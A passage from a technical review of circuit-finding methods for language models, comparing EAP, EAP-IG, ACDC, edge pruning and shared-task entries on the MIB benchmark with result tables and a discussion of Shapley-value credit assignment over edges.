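| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Easy science | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| Easy science | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
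| Hard science | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

EAP-IG on inputs has a higher CPR than EAP in all eleven settings, but it has a lower CMD in only four and ties in four others. This may be because integration improves the signs of the scores more than their sizes. A wrong sign harms a circuit built from signed scores but does not affect one built from absolute scores.

Interpolating activations gives the lowest or joint lowest CMD on the names task in all four models, but it does much worse than a single gradient on the science questions in Llama. Errors in comparing scores from different stages could be responsible, since Llama has the most layers to integrate separately, but the method does well on names and arithmetic in the same model.

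Patching every edge individually takes so long that Mueller and colleagues did it in only a few settings, and with fewer prompts. On the names task, the resulting CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where EAP-IG on inputs scored 0.02. The smaller number of prompts could explain part of the gap. They also point out that ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Uniform gradient sampling accounts for combinations of edges by learning a mask for each edge while many masks vary at once. It scored 0.03 on the names task in both models but 0.20 on the multiple-choice task in Qwen, so accounting for combinations did not guarantee a better circuit.

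### Small circuits and known circuits

Small EAP-IG circuits can perform far worse than the method's MIB scores suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as ACDC's kept 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to work comparably well. This test is harsher than MIB's because accuracy can collapse even when the answer margin has only shrunk.

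ACDC's advantage may come from testing each edge with its earlier removals still in place, which lets it detect when those removals have made a backup important. It follows roughly one order of removing edges, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders.

To test whether edge scores recover a known circuit, MIB includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform the names task with a circuit they had specified. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

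| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge alone | 0.28 |

Interpolating activations does best here, but averaging along the input path does not improve on a single gradient. Oddly, patching scores most of the circuit's edges below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, so its scores do separate the two groups. A difference in sign convention could cause this reversal, as could circuit edges that oppose the right answer. Redundancy alone would push the scores of circuit edges towards zero, but would not explain why they fall below those of edges that do nothing.

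*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a broader test on 16 small models whose circuits are known. EAP-IG wrongly included an average of 0.54 edges per model, and EAP 0.85. Missed true edges made up 75 per cent of EAP-IG's errors and 72 per cent of EAP's. CircuitLasso, which selects edges with a sparsity penalty, had the same total error as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 models.

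### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on MIB's methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. The two approaches that stood out were combining the scores of several methods and removing edges whose effects were unstable.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three ways of combining edge-scoring methods. The first averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The second uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which trains the masks for all edges jointly. The third, a hybrid, averages the edge-pruning scores with the three sets used in the first.

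In their entry, Nikankin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose average score changed sign between samples. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, filled the rest by absolute score, and used integer programming to choose the edges.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2 names | CMD: Qwen names | CMD: Qwen multiple choice | CPR: GPT-2 names | CPR: Qwen names | CPR: Qwen multiple choice |
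|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Average of the three EAP scores | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Filter for unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

The first row comes from Mondorf and colleagues, who report the baseline's scores on the same private test as the entries. Arad and colleagues instead list EAP-IG's CMD as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08, figures that Mondorf and colleagues attribute to the public test. The filter does not improve on the private-test baseline in these three settings, and the hybrid only ties with it on average CMD. The filter's CMD was 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice task.

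The hybrid raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83. Averaging only the three EAP scores left it at 1.59, so the gain depended on edge pruning, which evaluates many edges together. Mondorf and colleagues also tuned the pruning to maximise CPR minus CMD on a validation set, which gave the hybrid an advantage over plain EAP-IG.

A third team scored whole paths from input to output. The method worked well on the names task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen was 0.57.

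### Variation between prompts and methods

Circuit scores usually combine results from many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that an edge's score on a single prompt is a random variable, because it depends on the prompt and its corrupted partner. They patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small on the names task and found that even these exact effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. EAP and EAP-IG added estimation error to this variation. Resampling the prompts, paraphrasing them or changing the method's settings often changed the circuits substantially.

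Exact Shapley values would still vary between prompts. Because they are linear in the metric, averaging them over prompts gives the Shapley values of the average metric, and the same is true of an exact path integral with a fixed path. A small sample of prompts can still estimate this average badly.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the consistency and specificity of circuits in five models on six tasks. Their circuits consisted of units, not individually chosen edges. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 per cent of units by EAP-IG score. The task's circuit contained every unit selected for at least half the prompts.

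When the units were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of the circuit for a single prompt. But ablating it reduced accuracy on its own task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With individual neurons, the overlap fell to 3.9 per cent, while the difference in accuracy loss rose to 29.4 points. Most of the large components in the circuits were shared across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were feed-forward blocks. High overlap between task and single-prompt circuits is therefore weak evidence that a score identifies what is distinctive about a task.

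The circuit found depends on the method as much as on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of large components for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more agreement between edge scores from a version of EAP that treats word positions separately and a related relevance-propagation method. The top 200 edges from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.42, compared with 0.058 or less expected from chance. Redundant edges could explain part of the disagreement, since different small circuits may support the same behaviour.

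### Gradient spectra and sets of heads

Zhang and colleagues' method, spectral circuit analysis, looks for gradients that agree across prompts instead of using corrupted prompts. They take 100 prompts with five paraphrases each, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and average over paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the variation among the gradients in each block of the network. A unit scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the block's gradients point the same way across prompts.

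On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they patched the top-ranked attention heads and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. Their rankings performed about as well as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and did better within the first ten heads on four tasks. On the names task, all ten top-ranked heads from both their method and EAP-IG were in the 26-head circuit found by hand.

Given these results, spectral analysis is competitive for ranking heads, but it does not divide credit among them, because its scores are never negative and do not add up to a change in output. It also uses weight gradients, which measure the effect of changing the model slightly rather than of replacing a head's activation. It can rank heads without corrupted prompts, although the experiments still used them to test the ranking.

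Vaidyanathan and colleagues address redundancy more directly by patching sets of heads. Their method, JuntaLearner, starts with large sets and moves to smaller ones, gradually favouring heads whose sets have strong effects. It can also hold some later heads at their clean values so they cannot compensate for the patched ones.

In the names task, patching the group of primary name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over sets of later heads held at their clean values, the effect was 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups, so the primaries ranked first. Across five tasks and three models, removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage than removing EAP-IG's, even after subtracting the damage to other tasks.

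This method averages over sets, which makes it more like the Shapley value than single-head patching is. But its scores are not Shapley values either, because it learns which sets to draw instead of weighting them as random orders would, and because holding later heads fixed changes the cooperative game.

### Shapley values over edges

No published study appears to have computed ablation Shapley values for all the edges of a language model. The closest is *Circuit Fingerprints*, but the players in its game are a head's three inputs, not the individual edges into the head.

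Path credits can be compared directly with exact Shapley values on a small set of edges. Sampling 1,000 orders of all the edges in GPT-2 small would take about 32 million forward passes for each pair of prompts. But if researchers chose 15 edges and kept all the others clean, there would be only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ combinations. Running them all would give exact Shapley values in about as many forward passes as patching every edge of GPT-2 small once. Raising the 15 masks together would give the path credits for the same game, with the same metric and baseline. The choice of edges would matter, because the two methods would agree too easily on a set without redundant or interacting edges.
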